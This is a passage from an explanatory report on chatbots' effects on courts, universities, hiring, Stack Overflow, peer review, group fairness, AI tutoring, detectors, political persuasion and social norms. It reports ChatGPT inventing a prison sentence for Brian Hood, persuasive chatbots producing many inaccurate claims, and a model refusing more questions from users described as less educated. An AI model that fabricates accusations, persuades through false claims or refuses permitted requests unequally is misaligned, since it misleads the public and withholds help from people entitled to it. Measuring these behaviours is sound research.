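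Errors may also have become harder to spot. Hicks reports a test by Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped good arguments, or relied on decisions that courts had since set aside. Subtler mistakes are more expensive to check for. Anyone can find out in a minute whether a case exists, and the Free Law Project, a non-profit organisation, offers a free tool for this. But someone has to read the case to find out whether it supports the point, and spotting a needless concession requires a lawyer who knows the client.

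Opponents and courts are the first who have to check AI-assisted filings. Linda Kevins, a New York judge, warned in January 2026 that fake citations wasted the time and money of both, as AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reported. Judges have responded by penalizing the lawyers. One barred a Californian lawyer from an insurance case and ordered him to pay the other side's costs up to $10,000, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. Another fined a lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course, but still granted part of his motion. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that the state's highest court fined a lawyer over police testimony fabricated by ChatGPT. Amir's *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* (2026)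 describes a judge who removed lawyers after discovering that both sides were using AI.

Courts have also started to change their rules. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new rule in one southern state that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". Rules and fines are better suited to lawyers, who can lose their licences, than to the self-represented people who account for most of the cases in the database. A court can dismiss a self-represented person's claims, as one in Maine did in 2023, but some of these people turned to a chatbot because they could not get a lawyer.

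This evidence suggests that courts have adapted, mostly by using powers they had before chatbots existed. The first errors were easy to check, which helped. The database is weak evidence of how well courts will handle bad arguments based on real cases, because a judge who doesn't notice that an argument is bad won't write a decision saying so.

### The Hood complaint

Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire in Australia, learned from voters that ChatGPT was linking him to a bribery scandal at a banknote-printing business. According to Wang and colleagues, ChatGPT generated the false claim that he had pleaded guilty and been sentenced to two years and three months in prison. Hood had worked for the business and was the person who reported the bribery. In March 2023 his lawyers sent OpenAI a "concerns notice", the first formal step towards suing for defamation.

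Defamation law protects people's reputations while leaving others free to speak. It gets some help from the risks accusers normally face. They may face a lawsuit or retaliation, so people tend to take an accusation more seriously when someone has put their name to it. In this sense an accusation is also a costly signal. Wang and colleagues point out that a chatbot can make one at almost no risk, and that it is hard to say who the author is.

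For his complaint to succeed, Hood would have had to prove that enough people had seen the answer to cause him serious harm, which is hard when each user reads it in a private conversation. He would also have had to show that OpenAI had published it. Australia's High Court had declined to treat Google as the publisher of the pages it links to, and Wang and colleagues think OpenAI could have made a similar argument, comparing itself to a bookshop. The comparison seems weak because a bookshop sells what other people have written, and no one else had written that Hood went to prison.

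OpenAI rejected the claim but made ChatGPT return an error message when a user asked about Hood, although questions about the scandal could still produce false statements about him. Hood abandoned the case before any court decided it. Wang and colleagues conclude that the question of responsibility remains open, but courts have begun to rule on it. In May 2025 a court in the US state of Georgia ruled for OpenAI against Mark Walters, a radio host, partly because the journalist who received the false answer had not believed it.

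One abandoned complaint is weak evidence of damage to the law. It also came from a mayor, who was better placed to complain than most people.

### Essays and degrees

Employers, clients and patients rely on universities to certify that graduates know their subject. Universities base much of this certification on unsupervised essays and other coursework. Before ChatGPT, teachers generally trusted Turnitin, a program that compares a student's text with earlier submissions and other sources. Warning students that teachers would use it also deterred many from copying. But a chatbot writes a new text each time, so Turnitin may find nothing to match. In two early studies that Wang and colleagues cite, a similar program flagged only 20% and 40% of ChatGPT's essays.

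In a study published in 2024, Peter Scarfe and colleagues at the University of Reading tested the whole exam system. They invented 33 psychology students, had GPT-4 write their answers to unsupervised online exams, and did not tell the markers. The markers missed 94% of these submissions and, on average, gave them higher grades than real students got. The study carried out the third step of the procedure as an experiment, using a model far weaker than the ones students have now.

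Many teachers first hoped for software that could detect AI writing. OpenAI released a detector two months after ChatGPT and said it was unreliable. It labelled 26% of AI-written text and 9% of human writing as likely to be AI-written. If a faculty had run it on 300 essays, 60 of them by chatbots, it would have flagged about 16 of those 60 and about 22 of the 240 that students wrote themselves, so most of the students it flagged would have been innocent. OpenAI withdrew it in July 2023 because of its low accuracy. Later detectors do better, but most of the students any detector flags will be innocent if few enough are cheating, and some detectors have made more mistakes with non-native writers of English.

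Universities have since moved towards controlling the conditions in which students write. The University of Sydney, for example, separates supervised assessments from open ones in which students may use AI. Berkeley's law school bars AI from most coursework, Hicks reports. She also cites a survey from the summer of 2026 in which 96% of summer associates, law students working at firms over the holidays, said they used AI there, up from 80% a year earlier. A ban may protect a degree as evidence of legal reasoning, but it leaves firms to find out for themselves whether graduates can use AI in their work. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, instead required his students to write with ChatGPT within weeks of its release, and said he "probably couldn't have stopped them" anyway.

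Supervised exams take staff time, and oral ones usually take more, so a university has a reason to put off switching to them. If it does, its honest students lose first, because their marks no longer distinguish them from the rest. Employers later take on the work of testing graduates themselves. The university may not notice for years, since applications and fees keep coming in. Of the institutions considered here, higher education is the most likely to decay unnoticed. Policy documents will not show this decay, but an assessor could look for it by repeating the Reading experiment, or by giving a sample of graduates a supervised test and comparing the results with their marks.

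(Whether chatbots help or hinder learning is a separate matter, on which trials of AI tutors disagree. A student can learn a great deal from a chatbot and still hold a degree that proves nothing.)

### Cover letters

Researchers have measured the loss of a signal most directly in hiring. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) used data from Freelancer.com, where employers post jobs and freelancers apply with a short written proposal. They used a language model to score how closely each application was tailored to its job. Before chatbots, employers were willing to pay noticeably more for a freelancer who had sent a tailored application, but afterwards they were not.

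That finding fits Spence's account, but it doesn't show how much harm followed. To estimate that, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market in which workers spend effort on applications and employers try to infer ability from them. They fitted the model to data from before chatbots, then simulated what would happen if applications carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. This is an extreme case, and real employers would presumably look for other evidence of ability.

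*Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) examined a large freelance platform that had introduced its own AI tool for writing cover letters. Freelancers who gained access to the tool wrote better-matched letters and heard back from employers more often. But across the platform, the link between a well-matched letter and a reply weakened by about half, and employers gave more weight to applicants' past work.

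The tool helped each user, but the letter lost value as a signal because so many people had the same help. Relying on past work instead probably hurts newcomers, who have none to show and used to be able to make up for it with a good letter. It benefits people who always had the skill but wrote badly, perhaps because they were working in a second language.

Both studies concern online freelancing, where an employer may have little besides a cover letter by which to judge a stranger. A hospital hiring a nurse can check her licence, ring her last employer and interview her. The loss of the cover letter probably matters much less there, so applying the 19% to the whole labour market would be a mistake.

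### Stack Overflow, Wikipedia and peer review

Some institutions depend on people helping others while solving their own problems. Programmers used to ask questions publicly on Stack Overflow, a website where other programmers answer, because this was often the quickest way to get help. The questions and answers stayed online for anyone to read. Programmers can now ask a chatbot instead, but nobody else sees the answer.

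del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2023), in *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?*, estimated how much of this public exchange disappeared after ChatGPT's release. To separate ChatGPT's effect from everything else that was happening to such websites, they used a difference-in-differences design:

effect = (change at Stack Overflow) − (change at comparison sites)

One study estimated ChatGPT's effect on Stack Overflow by comparing activity there with activity on similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and on mathematics forums, because ChatGPT was bad at mathematics at the time. The study attributed Stack Overflow's additional decline to ChatGPT and estimated it at 16% of weekly posts. The 2024 journal version put it at 25% within six months.

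The design assumes that, without ChatGPT, posting on all these sites would have followed the same trend. Nobody can verify that, though the choice of sites makes it plausible. Some Russian and Chinese users must have found ways to reach ChatGPT, which would make the estimate too low. Posts fell most for the most popular programming languages, which had the most text in ChatGPT's training data, and this suggests that chatbots caused the decline. Readers rated the remaining posts about as highly as before, which suggests that the site lost useful posts as well as duplicates and bad questions. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) also treats the decline as uneven, and a single percentage for the whole site probably hides large differences between subjects.

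Whether this is a harm depends on how people used the archive. A programmer who gets a correct answer in ten seconds is better off than one who waits an hour for a stranger to reply. But the next person with the same problem can no longer find that answer by searching, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues worry that future models will have less public text to learn from. That concern was stronger in 2023, because models can now read a program's documentation, run the code and check whether it works, so they depend less on people's old questions. They still can't learn from a solution that an engineer found last week and didn't share.

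The evidence for Wikipedia is weaker. The Wikimedia Foundation reported in October 2025 that human page views had fallen about 8% from a year earlier. It partly blamed AI answers and feared that fewer visitors would mean fewer volunteers and donors. This before-and-after comparison has no control group, and the foundation had recently improved its methods for telling human visitors from automated ones. Page views also measure reading, not editing. Finding out whether the encyclopedia is getting worse would require tracking the number of active editors and how quickly they correct errors, and comparing subjects that chatbots answer well with subjects they answer badly.

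In peer review, researchers assess one another's papers before publication. Detailed comments used to be a signal much like the cover letter, because an editor could assume that a reviewer who wrote two pages of them had read the paper. Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford studied how word frequencies changed in reviews for several AI conferences after ChatGPT's release. They estimated in 2024 that a language model had written or substantially altered between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text, with a higher share in reviews submitted close to the deadline. Unlike a detector, this method estimates the share for a whole set of reviews without accusing any single reviewer. However, it can't distinguish reviewers who used a chatbot to tidy their English from those who had it write the review without reading the paper themselves.

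Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues reported in *Science* in December 2025 that researchers who used language models produced more papers, and that sophisticated prose had become an unreliable guide to quality. They also found that the models lowered barriers for researchers whose first language is not English. Editors therefore have more papers to assess and fewer clues about which deserve attention. The extra reading falls on the same unpaid reviewers, who also have reasons to use chatbots. This doesn't prove that journals now accept worse papers. Researchers could test whether they do by comparing replication rates for papers reviewed before and after 2022.

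### Does AI destroy institutions by design?

Hartzog and Silbey (2025), two law professors at Boston University, draw a much bleaker conclusion. *How AI Destroys Institutions*, published in a law journal in 2026, calls current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". They argue that the damage follows when people use AI exactly as its makers intend. They describe this in terms of *affordances*, the properties of a thing that invite some uses and discourage others, as a mug's shape invites a person to lift it.

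The first charge is that AI erodes expertise. People hand over their work when its answers are good, then lose their skills and stop teaching them to their successors. Bad answers also harm the institution, because somebody has to find and fix the mistakes.

They argue that AI also hides the rules an institution follows and removes the points at which somebody could object to a decision, and that a machine has nothing to lose and no reason to defy its instructions. Their example of the kind of objection that would be lost is from 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided that a warning of incoming American missiles was false and did not pass it on.

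Finally, Hartzog and Silbey say that AI isolates people. Those who get used to a chatbot's flattery have less patience for colleagues who disagree with them. They cite a survey of workers who had received "workslop", AI-written material that makes more work for whoever has to use it. As a result, about half thought the sender less creative and less capable, and 42% thought the sender less trustworthy.

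They apply these charges to law, universities, journalism and democratic life. They call the usual remedies of ethics principles, individual consent and guardrails based on risk management "insufficient", and want outright bans on some practices, such as facial recognition surveillance. If they are right, most responsible-AI frameworks would fail even if every company fully complied.

Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University's law school, asked in reply what they are comparing AI with. Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* reprints his summary, in which he says that they measure AI against institutions as they ought to work. Real courts are slow and expensive, and many people go through them without a lawyer. For someone in that position, a chatbot's imperfect help replaces no help at all. (Perlman disclosed that Claude had been "exceptionally helpful in drafting" his reply, which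 either side could use as evidence.)

Paul Horwitz reviewed both articles for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, and thought Perlman's question somewhat beside the point. Hartzog and Silbey care about how an institution's members relate to one another, which a count of better and worse results doesn't measure. Horwitz doubts, however, that AI started the decline. He argues that people had stopped respecting institutional roles well before ChatGPT, citing the revolt of *New York Times* reporters against their opinion editor in 2020, and that AI is speeding up the process. He also explains why the two sides don't address each other's arguments. Perlman weighs costs against benefits, while Hartzog and Silbey can be read as applying a precautionary principle, under which a threat this grave and irreversible justifies action before it is proven.

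Marcus, in *How Generative AI is destroying society*, praised the article but wished its title said "generative AI", since the argument concerns current systems and not every possible one. Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog (2026), on the podcast *Scaling Laws*, discussed the tension between the article's sweeping diagnosis and its incremental remedies, as well as the case for tools built for a particular institution.

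Another problem with the evidence on chatbots is that several of the article's main examples concern systems that officials use to make decisions, such as an unexplained tax demand or a sentence that a judge has taken from software. These examples are serious, but in the court cases above, litigants used the chatbots. The judges investigated, gave reasons in public and held a named person responsible, which is close to the opposite of short-circuiting a decision.

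The other cases fit the thesis to different degrees. Stack Overflow is fairly good evidence for the claim about isolation, because people who used to ask one another now ask a machine. Universities are evidence for the claim about expertise wherever they keep awarding degrees for essays that students did not write. Employers on freelance platforms adapted by finding another signal, although newcomers were probably worse off as a result.

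This variety is hard to reconcile with the claim that chatbots' design makes them destroy institutions. Much the same chatbots reached all these institutions at about the same time, so if design determined the outcome, the damage should be similar everywhere. The damage seems to depend more on how much a replacement check costs and on whether the people who would have to pay for it are the ones who suffer without it. A judge who receives a fake citation is affected immediately and can impose a fine, while a university that awards a degree to a student who learned little may lose nothing for a decade.

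Hartzog and Silbey could answer that a few years is too short a test. They predict a gradual loss of skill, and the lawyers and judges who catch today's errors trained without chatbots. The evidence so far can't rule that out. Testing it would require comparing whether lawyers who trained before and after 2022, working without AI, notice a bad concession in briefs that cite real cases.

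## Measuring effects on social groups and public opinion

To find an effect on a social group, an assessor has to measure that group separately, and the data to collect depend on how the group might lose out. For example, if clients on a freelance hiring platform stopped giving weight to cover letters, newcomers might get fewer replies. A platform that tracked only its average reply rate could miss this loss because other freelancers' gains would offset it.

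A chatbot may give some people worse answers than others to the same request, which is unequal treatment. Even if it answers everyone equally well, it may mostly help those who were already doing well, which is unequal benefit. It may also harm people who never use it.

| | What to compare | Data needed | Who can get them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal treatment | Answers to requests that differ only in a sign of the user's group | Matched requests and access to the current model | Anyone with an account |
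| Unequal benefit | An outcome such as an exam mark, with and without the chatbot, group by group | A starting measure, each person's group, access given at random, and a final test without AI | Schools or employers working with researchers |
| Harm to non-users | What happens to people outside the chatbot's user base | Records of decisions about them, such as accusations or rejections | The institution that made the decisions |

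Unequal treatment is by far the easiest effect to test, which is probably why so much of the research concerns it. But passing such a test doesn't rule out other harms. A chatbot that gives every pupil the same excellent explanation will still widen the gap between pupils if only the confident ones think to ask for it.

### Unequal treatment in the answers

In the 1960s psychologists studied prejudice about language by playing recordings of one bilingual speaker in two languages. Listeners thought they were hearing two people and rated each of them. Hofmann and colleagues adapted this technique, known as the matched guise, in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024). They took pairs of texts with the same meaning, one in African American English ("I be so happy") and one in standard American English ("I am so happy"), and had language models describe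 the writer. For each adjective they calculated

score = average over all pairs of ln [ P(adjective | African American version) / P(adjective | standard version) ]

A score of zero means the dialect made no difference, and a score of 0.7 means the model was about twice as likely to choose the adjective for the African American version. Insults such as "lazy" and "dirty" scored high. The models also gave verdicts in imaginary trials where the only evidence was a line of the defendant's writing. They convicted about 69% of the defendants who wrote in African American English and 62% of the others.

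The same models described African Americans favourably when the prompt named their race. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) points out that this gap between named and implied race was widest in newer models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-4. A developer that tests only with explicit labels could therefore conclude that it had solved the problem. The paper also brings together two likely causes. Filters that clean up training data remove a disproportionate amount of African American English, which makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major datasets. Reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, are about 4% less accurate on text in the dialect and often score the standard version higher.

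In 2025, Bui and colleagues ran similar tests with German dialects and found a different pattern. Every model they tested linked dialect speakers with negative traits, and the bias was stronger when the tests named the dialect than when they only used it. The most likely explanation is that developers had trained their models to speak well of African Americans but not of groups such as Bavarians.

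These experiments are better at detecting a prejudice than at showing how often it affects anyone, because few people ask a chatbot for a murder verdict. In 2024, Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI studied something closer to ordinary use by taking real requests to ChatGPT and changing the user's name. They judged that about one pair of answers in a thousand differed in a way that reflected a harmful stereotype. That rate is low, but across a billion requests it would come to about a million answers. A name is also an explicit cue, and models already handled explicit cues best in Hofmann's experiments.

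Other tests check whether the answers are correct. Poole-Dayan and colleagues added short descriptions of the user to factual questions. Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, refused about 11% of questions when the user was described as less educated and not a native English speaker, compared with 3.6% when there was no description. This result is more directly useful to an assessor than a list of adjectives, because a person who gets no answer to a medical question is clearly disadvantaged.

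Quality also varies between languages. OpenAI had professional translators put a broad multiple-choice exam into 14 languages, and its system card for GPT-5, released in August 2025, gives scores of about 91% in Spanish, 88% in Swahili and 81% in Yoruba. The error rate in Yoruba is therefore about twice that in Spanish. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer models may well have narrowed the gap. A multiple-choice exam also doesn't measure whether the chatbot writes Yoruba that a Yoruba speaker would want to read.

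Whether the gap is a harm depends on the baseline. Someone who gets correct answers in Yoruba 81% of the time is probably better off than with no chatbot. She may still be at a disadvantage if she is competing with people who get better answers. She would be worse off than before if a public office replaced its Yoruba-speaking staff with the chatbot.

### Who learns more with an AI tutor

A chatbot's benefits are easiest to compare in education, where students take the same tests before and after. Three randomised trials of AI tutors reported in 2026 had very different results. Researchers state such results in standard deviations (SD), which make different tests roughly comparable. A gain of a quarter of an SD moves a mid-ranked student past about a tenth of her classmates.

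Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 students in 48 maths classes at 12 schools in Sierra Leone. Within each school and year group, half the classes used Gemini in half of their maths lessons for eight weeks, while the others had ordinary lessons. In the Gemini lessons, teachers wrote the opening prompts, students worked in pairs on a shared device, and the class then discussed what they had learned. On tests set by an outside firm, the Gemini classes gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.49).

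Students who were already good at maths gained most. For each SD by which a student's starting score was higher, the effect of Gemini grew by about 0.2 SD. If the average effect applies to a student with an average starting score, the effect for other students is roughly

effect = 0.26 + 0.20 × *z*

where *z* is the number of SDs by which a student started above the average. A student one SD above gained about 0.46 SD, while one who started as far below gained only 0.06. Google and Fab AI are frank about this, and write that in education "new tools frequently widen achievement gaps rather than close them". The weaker students did not learn less than before, so on a before-and-after comparison nobody was harmed. They could still lose if places at the next school go to the students with the highest marks.

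The trial compares Gemini lessons with ordinary ones, and they differed in more than the use of AI. Teachers in both groups had the same training, but only the Gemini classes followed the training's pattern of paired work and discussion, which may explain some of the gain.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed remedial maths students in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. Some year groups practised on Khan Academy, an education website, with its AI tutor Khanmigo, while others continued with their usual teaching and software. The gain was 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year, about what one would expect from Khan Academy without the tutor. Nearly all the students tried Khanmigo, but the typical student wrote to it in only 17% of the exercises where they made a mistake. About one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

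Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable differences between groups of students, though their data could rule out only large ones. They had chosen only students who were behind in maths, so a small gain for all of them slightly narrows the gap with the rest of the school. An intervention can therefore reduce inequality even if it helps every subgroup in the trial equally. This one cost around $15 per student per year, much less than a human tutor.

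The third trial, reported by Liu, Sweet and colleagues in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, found harm. It studied 2,379 students at the University of Maryland in the autumn of 2025. Fifteen of 30 instructors, chosen at random, added the university's AI assistant to their courses (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). In courses taught by instructors from both groups, final grades were 0.37 SD lower with the assistant. Across all courses, they were 0.29 SD lower, which was not significant at the usual 5% level. The estimated loss was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to university as for other students.

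Brendan Bartanen, an education professor, doubts that the assistant caused this. In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (2026), he points out that only about 15% of the students who had access ever opened it, and about 40% of those did so only once. If the whole effect came from using the assistant, the average loss for each user would be

0.29 / 0.15 ≈ 1.9 SD

A drop that large would take a student from the middle of the class to about the bottom 3%, sometimes after a single session, which is hard to believe. Giving students access might have changed the course for everyone, for example if instructors or students began to treat the AI as a substitute for class discussion. Liu and colleagues did find much less participation in online course activities. But with only 30 instructors, a few strict markers in one half could also produce a large difference, since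 instructors normally set the grades themselves. The larger loss among first-generation students depends on the same comparison, so it is best treated as a reason for further study.

A fourth trial supports the view that how teachers use AI matters a lot. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, had instructors design their own AI activities, such as practice tutors and role-play with simulated clients, and randomized which classes started first. The AI classes gained 0.32 SD in supervised exams. The researchers compared each class with the same instructor's earlier classes, which removes fixed differences in how strictly instructors mark. They also excluded classes whose exams did not reliably keep AI out, although they added that rule after registering their plan. The instructors had volunteered and received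 a lot of technical help, so a university that just buys a tutor for everyone should expect a smaller gain.

A school can't tell from these averages whether its own weaker students will benefit. To find out, it would need to test students before they start, record who uses the tutor and for what, and decide in advance which groups to compare. It would also need enough students in each group, and most trials have too few. Barshay reports that another AI tutor, Goblins, seemed to reach many students who were still learning English, perhaps because they could talk to it in Spanish. That study was not randomised, so it can't show that the tutor taught them more, but it suggests that a feature as simple as speech may determine who benefits.

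### People who never used the chatbot

A student who writes her whole essay herself can still lose marks because of chatbots if her university's AI detector wrongly flags it as AI-written.

Many early detectors relied on *perplexity*, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of *N* words it is

perplexity = exp[ −(1/*N*) × Σ ln P(word | the words before it) ]

If a language model gives every word in a text a probability of one in ten, the text's perplexity is 10. If it gives every word one in fifty, the perplexity is 50. Chatbots tend to choose likely words, so low perplexity suggests that a chatbot wrote the text. But people writing in a second language also tend to use common words and familiar phrases, so their writing can be mistaken for a chatbot's.

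In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors of AI-written text on 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. On average, the detectors labelled 61% of the TOEFL essays as AI-written but made few mistakes with the American ones. When the researchers had ChatGPT make the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays richer, the average fell to about 12%, so honest students could have reduced their risk of a false accusation by using ChatGPT.

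Developers have since built detectors that learn from large collections of human and AI writing instead of relying on perplexity alone, with much better results. Turnitin reported in 2023 that, in its own test on texts of at least 300 words, its AI detector wrongly flagged 1.4% of those by non-native writers and 1.3% of those by native writers. Jiang and colleagues at ETS, which runs the TOEFL, found no bias against non-native writers in 2024 when they trained detectors on essays from the GRE, an entrance test for graduate study. Jabarian and Imas at the University of Chicago found in 2025 that one commercial detector, Pangram, could keep false accusations below one in 200 and still catch most AI text.

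So the claim that AI detectors in general are biased against non-native writers is out of date. It may still be true of a particular detector, especially an old or free one, or of short texts. Equal error rates also do not mean equal harm, because one student might lose a mark after a finding of cheating and another might lose her visa. To measure the harm, a university would have to record accusations, appeals and penalties by first language. Testing the software on sample essays is much easier, but it doesn't show what lecturers do with the score.

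The same applies to other non-users. Finding out whether chatbots cost newcomers work requires the hiring platform's records, and finding out who waits longer at a public office requires the office's own. A trial that compares users with non-users can also mislead here. If a freelancer with an AI tool wins a job that another freelancer would have got, the trial counts one gain and uses the loser as its baseline. (Researchers call this interference.)

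### Persuasion in experiments

Chatbots might also shift public opinion. Two large sets of experiments on this appeared in December 2025. In one, published in *Nature*, Lin and colleagues had each participant talk to a chatbot that argued for a leading candidate in the 2024 US presidential election or the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In the US experiment, which had about 2,300 participants, the chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the chatbot arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, where people had probably heard less about the candidates, opposing voters moved by around 10 points. In all three countries, the chatbots that argued for right-wing candidates made more false claims.

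In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in Britain talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated how far they agreed with a political statement before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared the change with that of people who had no such conversation. A model told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, and one told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6.

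Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring a chatbot's arguments to each person's age, politics and fears, which people often worry about, added less than half a point to its persuasive effect on average. Further training for persuasion mattered more. They built a reward model that predicted how far each possible reply would change a person's mind, and used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidates at every turn. For a small model that anyone can download, this raised the effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly the level of a version of GPT-4o. A rule that covers only the largest models would not cover such a model.

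Conversations with GPT-4o, which lasted nine minutes on average, produced a shift of around 10 points. About 40% of that shift, or about 4 points, remained a month later, which is quite durable for such short conversations.

The most persuasive settings were also the least accurate. Each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Instructing a model to use facts made it produce more of these claims, including inaccurate ones. With that instruction, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, about 62% of them accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than 10, about 78% of them accurate. A participant therefore heard nine or ten inaccurate claims instead of about two. Feinberg's distinction between changing minds by argument and by fraud is hard to apply to a conversation that contains a good deal of both.

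Some of the same researchers later compared AI with skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used only text conversations and tested models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the issues, had paid time to prepare and could win up to £1,000.

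| Persuader | Shift in opinion, compared with a chat about something else |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

The AI's main advantage was speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its advantage might therefore shrink in doorstep canvassing or a televised debate, where people can't read a 300-word reply at a glance. But the advantage extended beyond questionnaire answers to donations. In another experiment, the AI raised more than three times as much real money for Save the Children as professional canvassers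 did by text.

### From a survey to an election

These trials show that a chatbot can change people's stated opinions in a conversation. An election outcome also depends on how many voters have such a conversation, how long the effect lasts, and whether it changes a vote. A rough formula for the average shift across an electorate is

average shift = share of voters reached × immediate shift × share of the shift that lasts

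If 5% of voters talked to a persuasive chatbot a month before polling day, the average shift across all voters would be 0.05 × 10 × 0.4, or 0.2 points on a 100-point scale. This overstates the effect on votes, since someone whose support for a candidate rises from 20 to 24 points will still vote against them. If rival campaigns use equally persuasive chatbots, their effects will also partly cancel out. But a small effect could still decide an election as close as the 2000 US presidential race, which was decided by 537 votes in Florida.

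Sceptics doubt that persuasive chatbots would reach many voters. The participants were paid to talk about politics with a chatbot that argued for one side, and few people would choose to do that at home. In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), Simon and Altay argued that people who fear AI's effect on elections underestimate how hard mass persuasion is when campaigns are already competing for very little attention. Older evidence supports them. In 2018, Kalla and Broockman reviewed field experiments on canvassing, phone calls and advertising in American general elections, and their best estimate of the effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. Many of those methods also look effective when researchers pay participants for their attention.

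In 2025, Chen, Kalla and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter with a chatbot would cost between $48 and $74, including the cost of getting people to talk to it, compared with about $100 by ordinary campaign methods. However, they thought campaigns could still reach far more people by ordinary methods.

The sceptics' argument is strong for campaign chatbots, which voters must be persuaded to use, but weaker for the general-purpose chatbots that people already consult. Luettgau and colleagues found that about 13% of eligible British voters had used one for information relevant to their vote in the week before the 2024 general election. In their experiments, such conversations improved people's knowledge of politics about as much as searching the internet did. But this use also means that a sizeable part of the electorate now gets political information from a few companies. A slight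 slant in one company's chatbot would affect all its users in the same direction, with no rival campaign to counter it. Such a slant could be unintentional, whereas European officials' term for the main danger, "harmful manipulation", suggests intent.

In 2025, Westwood and colleagues had about 10,000 Americans judge answers from leading chatbots. Most participants, including many Democrats, thought nearly all the models leaned left. A political lean may persuade users less if they notice it. Nobody has shown that this lean has moved public opinion, and the persuasion trials can't show whether it has, because their chatbots were instructed to persuade.

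A better test would follow a representative panel of voters for a year or more, record which chatbot each of them uses and for what, and ask for their opinions before and after a developer changes its model. If that chatbot's users change their opinions and similar people who use another chatbot don't, the model change is a plausible cause. Researchers should measure the spread of opinion as well as the average, because the average could stay the same if left-wing and right-wing users both drifted towards the same middling answer. Survey firms can collect the opinions, but only developers know exactly when a model changed and what it was telling people before.

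## Measuring effects on social norms

People follow many social norms partly because others do, so a norm can weaken while everyone's private opinion of it stays the same. An opinion survey can therefore show that most people disapprove of something without showing that most of them are about to start doing it. To find out whether chatbots are weakening a norm, researchers have to ask people about one another as well as about themselves.

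### What makes a rule a norm

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri set out an influential account of social norms in *The Grammar of Society* (2006) and turned it into survey questions in *Norms in the Wild* (2017). She calls the belief that most others follow a norm an empirical expectation, and the belief that most others think people ought to follow it a normative expectation. If either belief changed, many people would stop following the norm.

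That dependence on other people distinguishes a norm from other regular behaviour. Most people carry an umbrella in the rain, but they would do so even if nobody else did. Someone who would refuse to lie even if everyone around them lied is following a moral conviction rather than a norm. Browning and LeCun, in *AI Chatbots Don't Care About Your Social Norms*, add that norms differ from conventions because people tend to punish anyone who breaks them, whether openly or just by avoiding the person.

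For the norm that people should write their own condolence letters, a survey could ask:

| What to find out | Question |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | The last time you sent condolences, did a chatbot write any of the message? |
| Personal belief | Do you think people should write condolences themselves? |
| Empirical expectation | Of ten people you know, how many write their own? |
| Normative expectation | Of ten people you know, how many would say that people should? |
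| Dependence on others | If you learned that nearly all of them used a chatbot, would you use one too? |
| Punishment | What would you think of a friend whose letter turned out to come from a chatbot? |

Researchers can check respondents' guesses about other people against those people's own answers, and often pay respondents for accurate guesses. The hardest question is whether respondents' own behavior depends on what others do, because people are bad at predicting how much others would sway them. A safer method is to split the sample randomly, tell one half that most people write their own letters, tell the other half about a group in which few do, and compare what each half plans to do. If the two halves plan the same thing, writing one's own letters probably isn't a norm.

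When people's beliefs about what others do conflict with their beliefs about what others think is right, the beliefs about what others do seem to matter more. Bicchieri and Erte Xiao reported an experiment in 2009 in which participants divided money with a stranger. Some learned both what earlier participants had done and what those participants thought was right, and their choices followed what the others had done. An assessor who has room for only one extra question should therefore probably ask respondents how many people they think still follow the rule.

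### How a norm can collapse while attitudes stay put

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter explained why a group's average attitude is a poor guide to what the group will do. He imagined 100 people in a square, each with a *threshold*, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. At every step,

number rioting next = number of people whose threshold is no higher than the number rioting now

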